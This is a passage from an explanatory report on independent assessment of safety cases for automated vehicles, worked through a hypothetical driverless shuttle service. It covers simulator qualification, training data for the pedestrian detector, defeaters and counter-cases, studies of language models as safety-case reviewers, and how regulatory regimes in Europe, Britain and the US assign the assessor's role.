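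Forty matching runs are a small sample. Even if the simulator and the track agreed on pass or fail every time, they could still disagree in up to about 7% of similar cases, by the rule of three. A comparison on a dry track also doesn't test the simulator for wet cobbles, where reflections may cause sensor errors.

The assessor should ask for the simulator's list of known errors and check what the developer did about each. If the list shows that simulated rain does not affect the laser scanner, for example, the assessor cannot rely on any simulated result about detection in rain. An empty list is more worrying than a long one. Every simulator has errors, so an empty list suggests that nobody has looked for them.

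On 7 October 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international scheme for qualifying the virtual environments in which developers test automated driving (ISO, 2026). Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November that the scheme covers how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how people use it.

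Looking at how a simulator is used is sensible, because even a good one can produce bad evidence. For example, an engineer might test a pedestrian detector in a simulator that was built to test route planning and shows pedestrians as plain cylinders.

A hurried reader of a certificate might miss that the scheme does not cover the validation of individual models, such as the model of a sensor or of the vehicle's movement, and does not evaluate the driving system. The shuttle developer could therefore have a qualified virtual environment that contains a poor model of its laser scanner. The assessor would need separate evidence for the scanner model, and then for the shuttle's behaviour.

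### Questions for a learned component

The pedestrian detector's training examples partly take the place of a specification. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B, 2022) points out that training data encode the developer's requirements for the software only implicitly, so nobody can review those requirements by reading them. The assessor has to examine the data instead.

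SCSC's document sets objectives and gives examples of how to meet them, without prescribing a method. The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) supplies more of a procedure. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, its data, its training, its verification and its deployment, and each stage produces evidence and a part of the safety argument. AMLAS requires developers to justify four properties of their data:

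| Property | What the assessor asks about the detector | A gap the answer might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the images resemble what the shuttles' cameras see? | The developer took them from car height, and the shuttles' cameras sit a metre higher |
| Completeness | Do they include everyone and every condition in the operating domain? | There are no wheelchair users at night |
| Accuracy | Are the labels right? | Labellers left out people half hidden by parked cars |
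| Balance | Are there enough examples of each kind? | Children make up 1% of the people shown |

Labels can be uncertain even when the labellers are careful. SCSC gives the example of somebody walking beside a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. If the labellers split evenly, the detector may switch between the two labels, and the shuttle might predict a cyclist's speed for a person on foot.

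Errors can also enter after the data is collected. SCSC has a separate objective that pre-processing, the preparation of data for training, must not introduce them. For example, a program that shrinks images to save computing time could reduce a distant child to three or four pixels. Developers also often start from a network that somebody else trained, and SCSC expects the safety argument to cover any unwanted behaviour that might come with it.

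A detector's score means little if the developer tested it on images it had already learned from. SCSC distinguishes training and test data, which the development team uses, from verification data, which other people use for an independent check. Its definition allows the verification data to overlap with the rest, but for the shuttles, the assessor should insist on no overlap. Two frames a tenth of a second apart in the same video are practically the same picture, so the developer should separate the data by journey, or better by street and date, rather than by file.

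Even a separate test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the engineers try 50 versions of the detector on the same images and keep the one with the best score, they have in effect fitted the detector to those images. AMLAS therefore keeps the verification data away from the developers while they build the model.

The assessor should then ask for the results by condition. Suppose the detector misses 34 of 10,000 people in a verification set, or 0.34%:

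| People and conditions | Number | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in dry daylight | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Adults in rain at night | 750 | 15 | 2% |
| Children in rain at night | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Wheelchair users | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The overall figure mostly describes adults in good weather. The detector is 50 times more likely to miss a child on a wet night than an adult on a dry day. It detected wheelchair users in all 50 images, but by the rule of three it could still be missing up to 6% of them. If the images show the same three people, the 6% limit is too low.

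The shuttles will meet things that were not in the training data. SCSC asks developers to protect against distribution shift, which occurs when the inputs in service differ meaningfully from those used in development. A gradual shift, such as the spread of electric scooters over two summers, is harder to notice than an abrupt one, such as a first snowfall.

A learned detector often gives a confident answer to an unfamiliar image, so the developer cannot rely on the detector alone to flag unfamiliar conditions. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an architecture in which separate guards monitor the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and trigger a recovery action. For the shuttles, a guard might detect heavy snow and bring the vehicle to a safe stop. The assessor should ask how often the guard misses an unfamiliar condition and how often it raises a false alarm. If the shuttles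 keep stopping for drizzle, the operator will be tempted to make the guard less sensitive.

AMLAS and SCSC-153B make an assessor much less likely to forget to ask about something, but neither specifies how good the answers must be. SCSC says its objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice and does not yet consider them proven through use. For example, whether a 5% miss rate for children is acceptable depends on how many chances the shuttle has to detect the same child before it must brake, so the rate has to be judged in the context of the whole vehicle.

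### When assessors should run their own tests

Assessors cannot repeat everything, and the developer remains responsible for producing the evidence. An independent test is worth running mainly when a failure could kill someone and the existing result depends heavily on the developer's choices. The pedestrian detector meets both conditions. The assessor should also test when two pieces of evidence disagree, for example if the simulator predicts gentle stops but passengers keep complaining about falls.

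The assessor can do many useful checks with little effort, such as recalculating the upper limits from the raw mileage, sorting the detector's errors by condition, or rerunning a simulation with the cyclists appearing half a second later. If a small change in the assumptions turns hundreds of passes into collisions, the original result was fragile.

International practice is moving towards some confirmatory testing by assessors. Under the European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), an assessor may use the description of the system and the claims in its safety case to choose test scenarios. The tests may be virtual, but they are expected to stay within what the simulation tools can handle. An assessor who doubts the simulator should test on a track instead, because rerunning the developer's simulator would reproduce its errors.

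To test the detector, the shuttle assessor could film 300 encounters with volunteers on the town's streets, including children, wheelchair users and people carrying umbrellas, on wet evenings and dry afternoons. If the detector recognised everyone in time, the assessor could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of encounters like those. That result would be far too weak to show that the service is safe, but the test would reveal a detector that fails one wheelchair user in 20, if enough of the volunteers use wheelchairs.

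The assessor should keep the recordings private until the developer has submitted its final version. If the detector fails, the developer will reasonably want to see the failures and may train the next version on them. The assessor then can't use the recordings to verify that version and has to film new ones.

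## Searching for flaws in the reasoning

The assessor has to attack the argument deliberately to find flaws in its reasoning, such as where the operator drew the wrong conclusion from a sound test or left an important question out of the safety case. A test with volunteers can reveal a fault in the pedestrian detector, but it can't reveal flaws like these.

People who write a safety case want to show that a system is safe, so they look for evidence that it is. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) regards confirmation bias as a natural concern here. This is the tendency to interpret information in a way that strengthens existing beliefs. Financial incentives make it worse, but engineers with nothing to gain have it too. An engineer who has to support the claim "the shuttle stops for every pedestrian" will collect the tests in which it stopped. Nobody has the job of supporting the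 opposite claim, so a cyclist's complaint about a near miss may stay in the customer service inbox.

A reviewer can pick up the same bias by reading the safety case in its author's order. Suppose the operator divides the claim about pedestrians into three parts: the shuttle detects the person, decides to brake, and has working brakes. A careful reviewer could examine the evidence for each part, find it convincing, and never ask whether the shuttle has enough room to stop.

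People who criticise an argument tend to question whether its premises are true but neglect whether they support the conclusion. They do better when asked to judge the two questions separately, so an assessor could record an answer to each for every step of the argument. It would also help the assessor to list the ways a shuttle could hit a pedestrian before reading the operator's argument, so that the argument doesn't influence the list.

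### Three doubts about one claim

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* sorts defeaters, the specific doubts that could defeat a claim, by what they attack. (The 2024 paper uses "assurance case" for the broader family of arguments that includes safety cases.) Suppose the operator supports its claim about pedestrians with 200 runs on a test track, in all of which the shuttle stopped for a dummy:

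| What the doubt attacks | Name | Doubt about the shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Undermining defeater | The engineers may have left failed runs out of the report. |
| The step from the evidence to the claim | Undercutting defeater | The dummies all stood or walked, so the shuttle might not stop for someone lying in the road. |
| The claim | Rebutting defeater | Someone may step off the kerb too close for the shuttle to stop. |

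The names vary. Bloomfield and Rushby, for example, use "undercutting" for the first two kinds.

The assessor can answer the first doubt. The track's owner keeps its own log, which shows 206 runs, six more than the report lists. Video of the missing six shows that the dummy's motor jammed before the shuttle moved, so the engineers had a good reason to leave them out and the evidence is still valid.

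The second doubt is partly justified. The operator runs 200 more trials with a dummy lying down, and the shuttle fails to stop in one. According to ambulance records, somebody lies on a shuttle route during service hours about once every four years. Even if a shuttle always reached the person before anyone helped, it would hit someone lying down about once in 800 years. The sample is small, but even at the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, about 2.4%, there would be one such collision in about 170 years, compared with the operator's estimate of one serious injury of any kind in nine years.

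The duty holder might reasonably accept this as a residual risk (a known risk that remains after the safeguards). The assessor checks the reasoning and asks what changes would make the duty holder reconsider the decision. Adding an evening service past the pubs should be one of them, because more people would be lying in the road.

The third doubt disproves the claim. If someone steps out 5 metres ahead of a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h, the shuttle covers more than 4 of those metres before its brakes act. Even on a dry road, it hits the person at about 28 km/h. No improvement to the detector can make the claim true.

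The operator could replace the original claim with a narrower one, such as "the shuttle stops for every pedestrian who comes into view at least 12 metres ahead on a dry road". It would then have to show how often people step out closer than that and how the shuttles reduce the danger, perhaps by slowing down beside crowded pavements. The assessor should object if the operator merely adds "where possible" to the original claim, because no evidence could refute the new wording.

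The doubt that invalidated the claim took a minute of arithmetic to confirm, while the one about people lying down took 200 trials. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that the order in which reviewers address defeaters can greatly affect the time and effort they need. It makes sense to start with doubts that are quick to check and would invalidate the claim if confirmed.

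### Listing and recording doubts

The simplest method is to go through the claims one at a time. For each claim, the assessor asks how it could be false, why its evidence might be unreliable, and whether it could be false even if the evidence is correct. Each answer becomes a defeater that somebody has to investigate.

A useful defeater identifies the flaw, the part of the argument it affects, and why it matters. For example, an operator can see what to fix from "The detector's test images contain no wheelchair users at night, so the claim about all pedestrians lacks support," but not from "The detector may be unreliable."

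Assessors also need a record of what happened to each doubt. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that engineers document these doubts, or defeaters, inconsistently and often poorly. It proposes a card that records who raised the doubt and their expertise, the software version, the reasons for pursuing or dismissing the doubt, any remaining risk, and what should trigger another review. A card for the doubt about the person lying in the road would show next year's assessor that the accepted risk depended on the service hours.

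Gohar and colleagues demonstrated the cards on two systems and left user studies for later, so it isn't known whether the cards help reviewers find more flaws. Filling one in for every minor doubt could take time away from looking for serious ones. The shuttle assessor might use full cards only for doubts about serious injuries.

### Eliminative argumentation

Eliminative argumentation establishes a claim by refuting every reason it might be false, which reverses the usual direction of a safety case. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists use this approach to establish theories. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein turned it into a method for engineers.

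The assessor or developer starts with the negative claim, such as "the shuttle fails to stop for a pedestrian", then lists everything that could make it true: the shuttle doesn't detect the person, detects them but decides to continue, has too little room to stop, or has faulty brakes. The developer then tries to refute each possibility with evidence, and has to refute them all because any one is enough to make the negative claim true.

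Even then, the positive claim follows only if the list is complete. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a newly installed electric light. An electrician shows that the bulb, switch and wiring all work, and concludes that the light is fine. But the owner also wants it to work next month, and the argument doesn't rule out a bulb that soon wears out. Similarly, a shuttle's sensor could work on the day of the test but become covered in road salt in winter.

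Some users of the method state their confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. This score helps track progress on one safety case, but it is a poor way to compare two. A developer who thought of three easy doubts and eliminated them all would score 3 out of 3, while a more imaginative developer might score 38 out of 40.

### Assurance 2.0 and the weight of evidence

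Assurance 2.0 is a framework that makes the search for defeaters part of building and reviewing a safety case. Robin Bloomfield, who helped write the 1991 British defence standard, developed the framework with John Rushby. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case used it.

One standard for a finished argument is "indefeasible" confidence, which means reviewers must believe that the main claim is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt would change their minds. This doesn't require certainty, because people can accept residual doubts if they have examined them and made a conscious decision about them.

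Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of reasoning to guarantee its conclusion as far as possible. If the shuttle developer argues that its service is safe because it has dealt with every hazard in the log, it must also claim that the log is complete and support that claim. If it can't, it should mark the gap openly. Adding the claim gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge.

When a reviewer attaches a doubt to part of the argument, the framework's software treats that part as unsupported, along with every claim above it. They stay unsupported until somebody refutes the doubt, changes the argument or the system, or accepts the doubt as a residual risk. The software tracks only the logical consequences, so people still have to judge whether a doubt is serious and whether the answer to it is adequate.

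The framework judges evidence by how well it discriminates between a claim and its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend formulas known as confirmation measures for this. One popular measure compares the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true with its probability if C is false:

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

A result well above zero means strong support, a result near zero means the evidence is worthless, and a negative result counts against the claim.

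Suppose the claim is that the shuttles always stop for children on scooters, and the evidence is the original 200 runs with standing and walking dummies. A shuttle that always failed to stop for scooters could pass those runs as easily as a perfect one. The probability of passing is therefore about 1 whether the claim is true or false, and the measure is zero.

Suppose the shuttle passes 50 tests with a dummy on a scooter. If it missed one child in ten, its chance of passing all 50 would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the measure would be 0.99. If it missed one in a hundred, it would pass all 50 about 61% of the time, and the measure would be 0.25. The tests are strong evidence against the larger fault but weak evidence against the smaller one, so the assessor has to decide which fault matters before calling the evidence strong.

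Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating these numbers in most cases. They think rough judgements of high, medium and low bring much of the benefit, which seems right, since an assessor would usually have to guess the probabilities. The useful part of the formula is the question behind it, which is whether this result would look any different if the claim were false.

Confidence in a whole safety argument is hard to express as a single number. If the argument depends on 20 independent claims and the assessor is 95% confident in each, the chance that they are all true is about 36%. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and found that all could give implausible results. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby call their own numerical methods "fairly weak" and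 suggest using them mainly to match effort to risk.

They advocate Assurance 2.0, and Bloomfield's firm, Adelard, sells software that supports it. Their 2020 paper reports "some success" in training engineers and managers, but doesn't measure whether reviewers who use the framework find more flaws than reviewers who don't.

### Writing a counter-case

A counter-case is an argument that the main claim is false. For the shuttles, it might start from "this service will seriously injure a pedestrian within a year". Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write it, because that team's viewpoint might lead it to doubts that the original authors would not expect.

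The team could begin with the vehicle, the routes and the incident log. It would look for the easiest way to make its claim true, perhaps a wet Saturday when the market is crowded and a delivery van hides the crossing. It would then collect evidence that this happens and that the shuttles handle it badly. It would open the operator's safety case only after that, to see whether the operator has already addressed the problem. The team will spend some time on doubts the operator has already dealt with, but working in this order keeps it from adopting the operator's way of dividing up the problem.

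Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a completely independent counter-case could produce irrelevant doubts. They suggest a shortcut in which the team turns each claim in the original case into a possible defeater. Because this shortcut follows the author's structure, it is likely to miss whatever the author left out. An assessor with enough time could do both, starting with the independent counter-case.

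A counter-case needs only one strong defeater to succeed. A failed counter-case is harder to interpret, because the team may have lacked time, imagination or access to records. The assessor should therefore report how long the team worked and which records it could see.

### How well people find flaws

Researchers have found flaws in real safety arguments, but there is little evidence of how many flaws a typical reviewer misses. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers independently search three industrial safety cases for faulty reasoning. An earlier version of the study, by Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, concluded that fallacies occurred often and followed common themes. The sample is small and about two decades old, and the fallacies the reviewers found can't show how many they missed.

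Reviewers may also disagree about which doubts are worth pursuing. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed ratings of 171 defeaters that a language model wrote about a car's adaptive cruise control and a protection system for the Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it was, and why it mattered.

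The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. The lowest was for the experts' scores on why the cruise control flaws mattered. The two experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), but chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement because both gave most defeaters the top score.

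Kappa can understate how well reviewers agree when nearly all the scores are the same, and the experts agreed moderately well about where the flaws were. But they disagreed often enough that an assessor shouldn't let one person dismiss a serious doubt. The study also covered only two experts, who judged doubts written by a machine. Finding a flaw in a safety case is a different task, and people might be better or worse at it.

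To test directly how well experienced assessors find flaws, researchers could plant known flaws in a realistic safety case and count how many the assessors find. Such tests are hard to arrange because companies keep their safety cases confidential. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, report that there is no public set of correct reviews to compare new ones with. An assessor who claims to have found all the important flaws therefore has little research to support that claim.

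### Language models as reviewers

*CoDefeater*, a 2024 paper, used language models to look for defeaters in two case studies. Yu and colleagues later asked language models to review whole arguments. They tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on four published assurance cases and used a fifth as a worked example. The five included arguments about a drug infusion pump, a messaging server and part of Baidu's self-driving software.

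Each model reviewed each case against four criteria: whether the argument is understandable, well formed, clearly expressed, and able to withstand criticism. The researchers tried three kinds of instructions and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. One researcher then rated every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an overall average of 1.95, where lower is better, when it had step-by-step instructions and an example. GPT-4o did worst, with 3.59, when it had neither. The models were most useful for checking an argument's form, where the best average for usefulness was 1.55. When they had to criticise the argument and find defeaters, no combination of model and instructions averaged better than 2.7.

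DeepSeek-R1 correctly found no evidence for the claim that the pump's designers had dealt with overdoses. Two different claims in the same argument were labelled G3, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence, although the second had some. All four models sometimes invented facts, missed claims that nobody had finished supporting, or overlooked duplicate labels. They also flagged documents as missing when the researchers hadn't given them those documents.

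The models' ratings of the quality of the arguments differed too. Another form of kappa, used for more than two reviewers, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. The models' average scores looked similar, so comparing only the averages would have hidden the disagreement.

These models are now well behind the best available, and current ones probably make fewer errors. The experiment has other limits that a better model wouldn't remove. One person judged all the reviews, without a list of the flaws the models should have found. The arguments had between 24 and 76 elements, whereas Yu and colleagues note that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

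*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which the correct answers were known, because researchers had planted structural defects in small argument diagrams. The diagrams had three to ten elements and were not safety cases. A language model found nearly all the defects, but it also wrongly flagged 11 of 112 correct diagrams, and for 6.2% of them its answer varied across three identical requests.

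The false objections were more common when an argument contained an exception, a premise that can block its conclusion. The model sometimes treated such a premise as support, which is worrying in a reviewer of safety cases because it means counting a defeater as evidence in favour. An ordinary rule-based program checked for the same classes of structural defect without errors and about a thousand times faster. An assessor should probably use such a program to look for circular arguments and missing evidence, and keep the language model for questions of meaning.

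Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate the next step, deciding which machine-written defeaters are good. They trained a program on defeaters that the two experts had rated the same way, and its average score was 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The program could help sort a long list, but it learned to reproduce the opinions the two experts shared. If both had underrated an unusual but important doubt, the program would learn to underrate similar ones.

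### Does a machine reviewer add independence?

A language model has no share options and no stake in the next contract, so in those respects it may be more independent than an employee of the shuttle developer. It can also read 600 claims without getting tired, and it costs little to run again after every software release.

If the developer used a language model to draft the safety case, an AI reviewer built on the same model could miss the same flaws. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a way to reduce this problem when searching for software defects. Some AI agents propose defects and others try to disprove them, including agents that haven't seen the earlier discussion and a critic from a different model family. Agarwal reports that this critic can catch errors that models from one family share.

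The method contributed to several confirmed security fixes, but Agarwal credits the structure around the models and states that the models found no vulnerability on their own. Software defects are also easier to confirm than flaws in a safety argument. A programmer can often run the code and see it fail, but the shuttle assessor may need weeks to find out whether the town's children ride scooters past parked vans.

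For the shuttles, the assessor could give a model from another family the vehicle description, the routes and the incident log, and ask it for a counter-case before showing it the operator's argument. A person would then check every serious doubt against the original records. The model adds another viewpoint, but it depends on documents that somebody chose to give it. If the crossing warden has started waving shuttles through and nobody has written it down, the model can't take that into account. And if the assessor stops reading carefully because the model has already reviewed everything, the assessment may end up with fewer independent readers than before.

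Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the models' reviews. They also cite a critical review by Graydon and Lehman, who found that more research was needed to establish whether language models can do this kind of work.

### The charge of false confidence

Some critics think the problem lies with safety cases themselves. A developer chooses the claims, selects the evidence and writes the story that connects them, and the polished result can persuade people who would have been more suspicious of test reports alone. Wagner and Carlan, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that regulators often receive incomplete and optimistic views of risk.

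For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine practitioners in fields such as cars, railways, aviation and medical devices. Some said the flexibility of assurance cases is dangerous if a manufacturer overlooks or omits part of the safety problem.

The same participants also valued safety cases for making communication clearer and thinking more rigorous, rating each benefit an average of 3.86 out of 5 for importance. One safety analyst said that writing an argument down exposes its assumptions and leads people to ask, "But do we have evidence that it is true?" Others said that safety cases can fill a gap when a product, like the shuttles, is too new for detailed regulations to exist. Seven of the nine recommended strengthening the analysis by involving more people, including external reviewers.

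Nine interviews can't show whether safety cases prevent accidents, and the participants had all chosen work that involved safety cases directly or indirectly. Within these limits, the reply is still persuasive, because the operator's belief that its shuttles stop for every pedestrian would be just as false if nobody had written it down, and an outsider would find it much harder to challenge.

The critics' point applies more strongly to a safety case that nobody has seriously attacked, and recording defeaters doesn't guarantee a serious attack. Gohar and colleagues warn that people can game the process to project false confidence. A developer could list 150 weak doubts, refute them all and present the total as proof of rigour. The assessor can test for this by asking which doubts led the developer to change the shuttles, the routes or a claim. If none did, the assessor should write some doubts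 that are harder to refute.

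## Which rules require an independent assessor and what force the findings have

An operator with no answer to a serious doubt may still be free to launch. Suppose the shuttle assessor reports, a month before the service opens, that nobody has shown the vehicles can stop in time on the wet cobbles of the main shopping street. What happens next depends on the law and the contract:

| Force of the finding | What it means for the shuttles |
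|---|---|
| Advice | The operator may launch anyway |
| A list of actions | The operator may launch, but must run wet-weather braking tests by an agreed date |
| A condition of approval | The shuttles must keep off that street in the rain until the operator has run the tests |
| A veto | No shuttle carries passengers until the finding is resolved |

An assessor's advice has more force if the operator has to overrule it in writing, because investigators will ask for that document early on if a shuttle later hits someone. A list of actions is only advice unless somebody has the power to stop the service when a deadline is missed. A condition has to be something people can check. If a condition refers to rain, for example, the operator and the council could disagree in good faith about whether drizzle counts.

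The power of veto usually belongs to a public authority, which may or may not rely on the assessor's report. Authorities and clients often answer a safety case with "no objection", which means the reviewer found no reason to stop the operator. That is a weaker claim than "this is safe". A reviewer who looked at a tenth of the claims can truthfully have no objection even if the rest contain a fatal flaw.

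The duty holder remains responsible for safety even after a favourable finding, mainly for practical reasons. The operator trains the remote assistants, installs the software and can suspend the service at any hour, whereas the assessor may have seen the shuttles for only three months. If the assessor's signature transferred responsibility, the operator would have a reason to hire a lenient assessor and then stop looking for problems. The assessor is still responsible for the quality of the assessment.

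### Applicant, assessor and authority

*Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) divides safety assessment among three parties. The applicant (the developer or the operator) provides the vehicle and asks for permission to use it. The assessor tests the vehicle and advises the authority. The authority sets the requirements and decides whether to grant permission.

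The assessor has to be independent of both the applicant and the authority, because the authority can also have an interest in the result. If a minister has promised driverless buses by the spring, the officials who have to deliver them may hope for favourable advice. An assessor on their staff might also hesitate to report a gap in the requirements those officials wrote.

In the proposed procedure, the applicant suggests a list of tests suited to the vehicle's operating domain, and the assessor checks it for gaps. The applicant then runs most of the tests, largely in simulation, and reports each result only as "fail", "acceptable", "fair" or "good" to keep the details confidential. The assessor repeats some tests physically as spot checks, and also tests anything for which the applicant's result is missing or looks inconsistent.

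If the vehicle fails a test, the assessor either advises against approval or recommends a condition. For example, a vehicle that fails only in poor light might be restricted to driving between sunrise and sunset. A result of "acceptable" counts as a pass with a non-conformity, and the applicant is asked to consider improvements. To catch a vehicle that barely passes every test, de Gelder and Op den Camp suggest starting it with 100 points and deducting one to three for each non-conformity, so that it fails when none are left.

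Those numbers are only an illustration and would need adjusting. A shuttle that barely passed each of 60 tests, losing one point each time, would pass overall with 40 points left, but an equally marginal shuttle that took 120 tests would fail. The starting number of points should therefore increase with the number of tests.

The four-level ratings are a bigger limitation. An assessor who sees only a rating of "good" can't tell that the dummy always stood upright or that the track was dry. The procedure was designed for deciding whether to permit road testing, and it seems a fair compromise for that purpose. For a service that carries passengers, the assessor should be able to see the results behind the ratings.

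### How the regimes differ

In British defence, the project team that appoints and pays the assessor is normally also the duty holder that decides what to do about the report, so the arrangement comes close to having only two parties. Military aircraft are a partial exception, because the Nimrod inquiry led to an independent airworthiness authority.

European railways have the most explicit requirement for an independent assessor. Under Commission Implementing Regulation 402/2013, which sets out the "common safety method" for judging risk, a company that plans a significant change to the railway must analyse the hazards and have an assessment body check the analysis and its results. The company normally appoints and pays this body, which must be accredited or officially recognised. After receiving the report, the company declares in writing that it has controlled the risks. It may disagree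 with parts of the report if it documents its reasons, so even here the assessor has no veto. However, the safety authority will see the report if the change needs authorisation.

The first step of this regime is weak because the company itself judges whether a change is significant. It must consider how novel and complex the change is and what a failure could do, and record its reasoning, but a company in a hurry still has an incentive to call its change minor.

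The railway regulation requires a second assessment body to accept an earlier report on the same system, but only if the company shows that the conditions of use and the risk criteria are equivalent. A rule like this would have stopped the shuttle operator from reusing its town A safety case in town B, where crowds are 20 times as common.

In the European Union, a road vehicle manufacturer applies to one member state's approval authority. The assessor is called a technical service, though the authority can also do the testing itself. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, contrasts this advance approval with American practice, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are in use. The EU also has a route for fully automated vehicles, which the law firm Pinsent Masons described as limited to small series, with a cap on how many vehicles of a type can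 be registered each year. Twenty shuttles would probably fit under such a cap, but any that the developer sold to other towns would count toward it too.

Under the UN regulation on automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, approval authorities and their technical services examine a safety case. Countries normally have six months after notification to object to a new UN regulation, so in early December 2026 manufacturers could prepare for the regulation but probably could not yet obtain an approval under it.

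Britain is building its own regulatory system under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government's consultation document, *Automated Vehicles*, describes three parts: type approval of the vehicle, authorisation to drive itself, and regulation while it is in use, which includes an independent function for investigating incidents. The outline includes no independent assessor to judge the safety case before launch, so officials would have to judge it themselves or hire someone to do so.

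The authorisation decision will rest on a Statement of Safety Principles. The transport minister, Lightwood (2026), announced a consultation on the draft on 17 June in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft was open for comment until 9 September and contains ten principles, with the aim that vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft does not cover the handover from the vehicle to a human driver, which is left to other rules.

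ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft principles but calls for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. An assessor would want the same. For example, the principles cover the protection of vulnerable road users, but an assessor can't decide from a principle alone whether a shuttle protects them if its detector misses 5% of children on wet nights.

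US federal law does not require an independent assessor. De Gelder and Op den Camp note that in the United States one organisation often acts as both applicant and assessor. Some developers voluntarily hire outside reviewers, but they can keep findings they don't like to themselves. Authorities mostly intervene after vehicles are in use, through investigations and recalls, although states can restrict services, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* lists cutting red tape among the strategy's aims, so a federal duty to hire assessors seems unlikely for now.

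For drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules but don't need the full certification of an airliner, European authorities use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. It grades safety measures by how much proof they need. At the lowest level, the operator declares that a measure is good enough. At the middle level, the operator supplies evidence such as test results. At the highest level, a competent third party has to accept the measure. The aviation authority decides whether the flights may go ahead. Under this method, the shuttle operator would declare that the folding seats are good enough, and a third party would have to accept the pedestrian detector.

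| Regime | Who appoints and pays the assessor | Who sees the assessment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| British defence | The ministry's project team | The project team, and senior safety managers if there is a dispute | The duty holder |
| European railways | The company making the change | The company, and the safety authority if the change needs authorisation | The company, and that authority |
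| EU vehicle approval | The authority tests or uses a technical service; the manufacturer pays | The manufacturer and the authority | The approval authority |
| Britain's 2024 Act | The outline names no separate assessor | The applicant and the government | The government |
| US federal rules | Nobody has to; some developers hire one | Whoever the developer chooses | The manufacturer, subject to recalls |
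| European drones, higher-risk flights | Usually the operator, where the method demands a third party | The operator and the aviation authority | The aviation authority |

The third column does not list the public. In most of these regimes, a passenger can learn that somebody approved the system but not what the assessor found.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

In April 2026, RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is not an autonomous system despite its name. It can steer, change lanes and handle junctions, but the driver must watch the road with hands ready to take over, and remains responsible throughout. Tesla's new name for it, Tesla Assisted Driving, is more accurate. The approval is therefore not evidence about whether the car could drive safely by itself, but it is still worth studying because the dispute over what RDW should publish would be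 much the same for a driverless shuttle.

Tesla could not use the ordinary approval route for the whole system, because parts of it conflict with UN Regulation 171, which covers this kind of driver assistance. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation allows exemptions for new technology. Tesla's *Article 39*, a public dashboard of its evidence, lists five exemption requests. One would let the car start manoeuvres by itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel. Another would let it exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic. The assessor's evidence matters more than usual under an exemption, because there is no settled rule to check the system against.

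RDW's work went well beyond an audit. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads over 18 months. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe, checked how Tesla had collected its data, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics.

But RDW won't publish the test results, the criteria it applied or the reasoning that connects the two. "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively," its general manager said, as quoted in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April and "at least as safe" in June, with no data for either claim. An outsider can't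 tell whether RDW had learned something between the two statements or was choosing its words more carefully.

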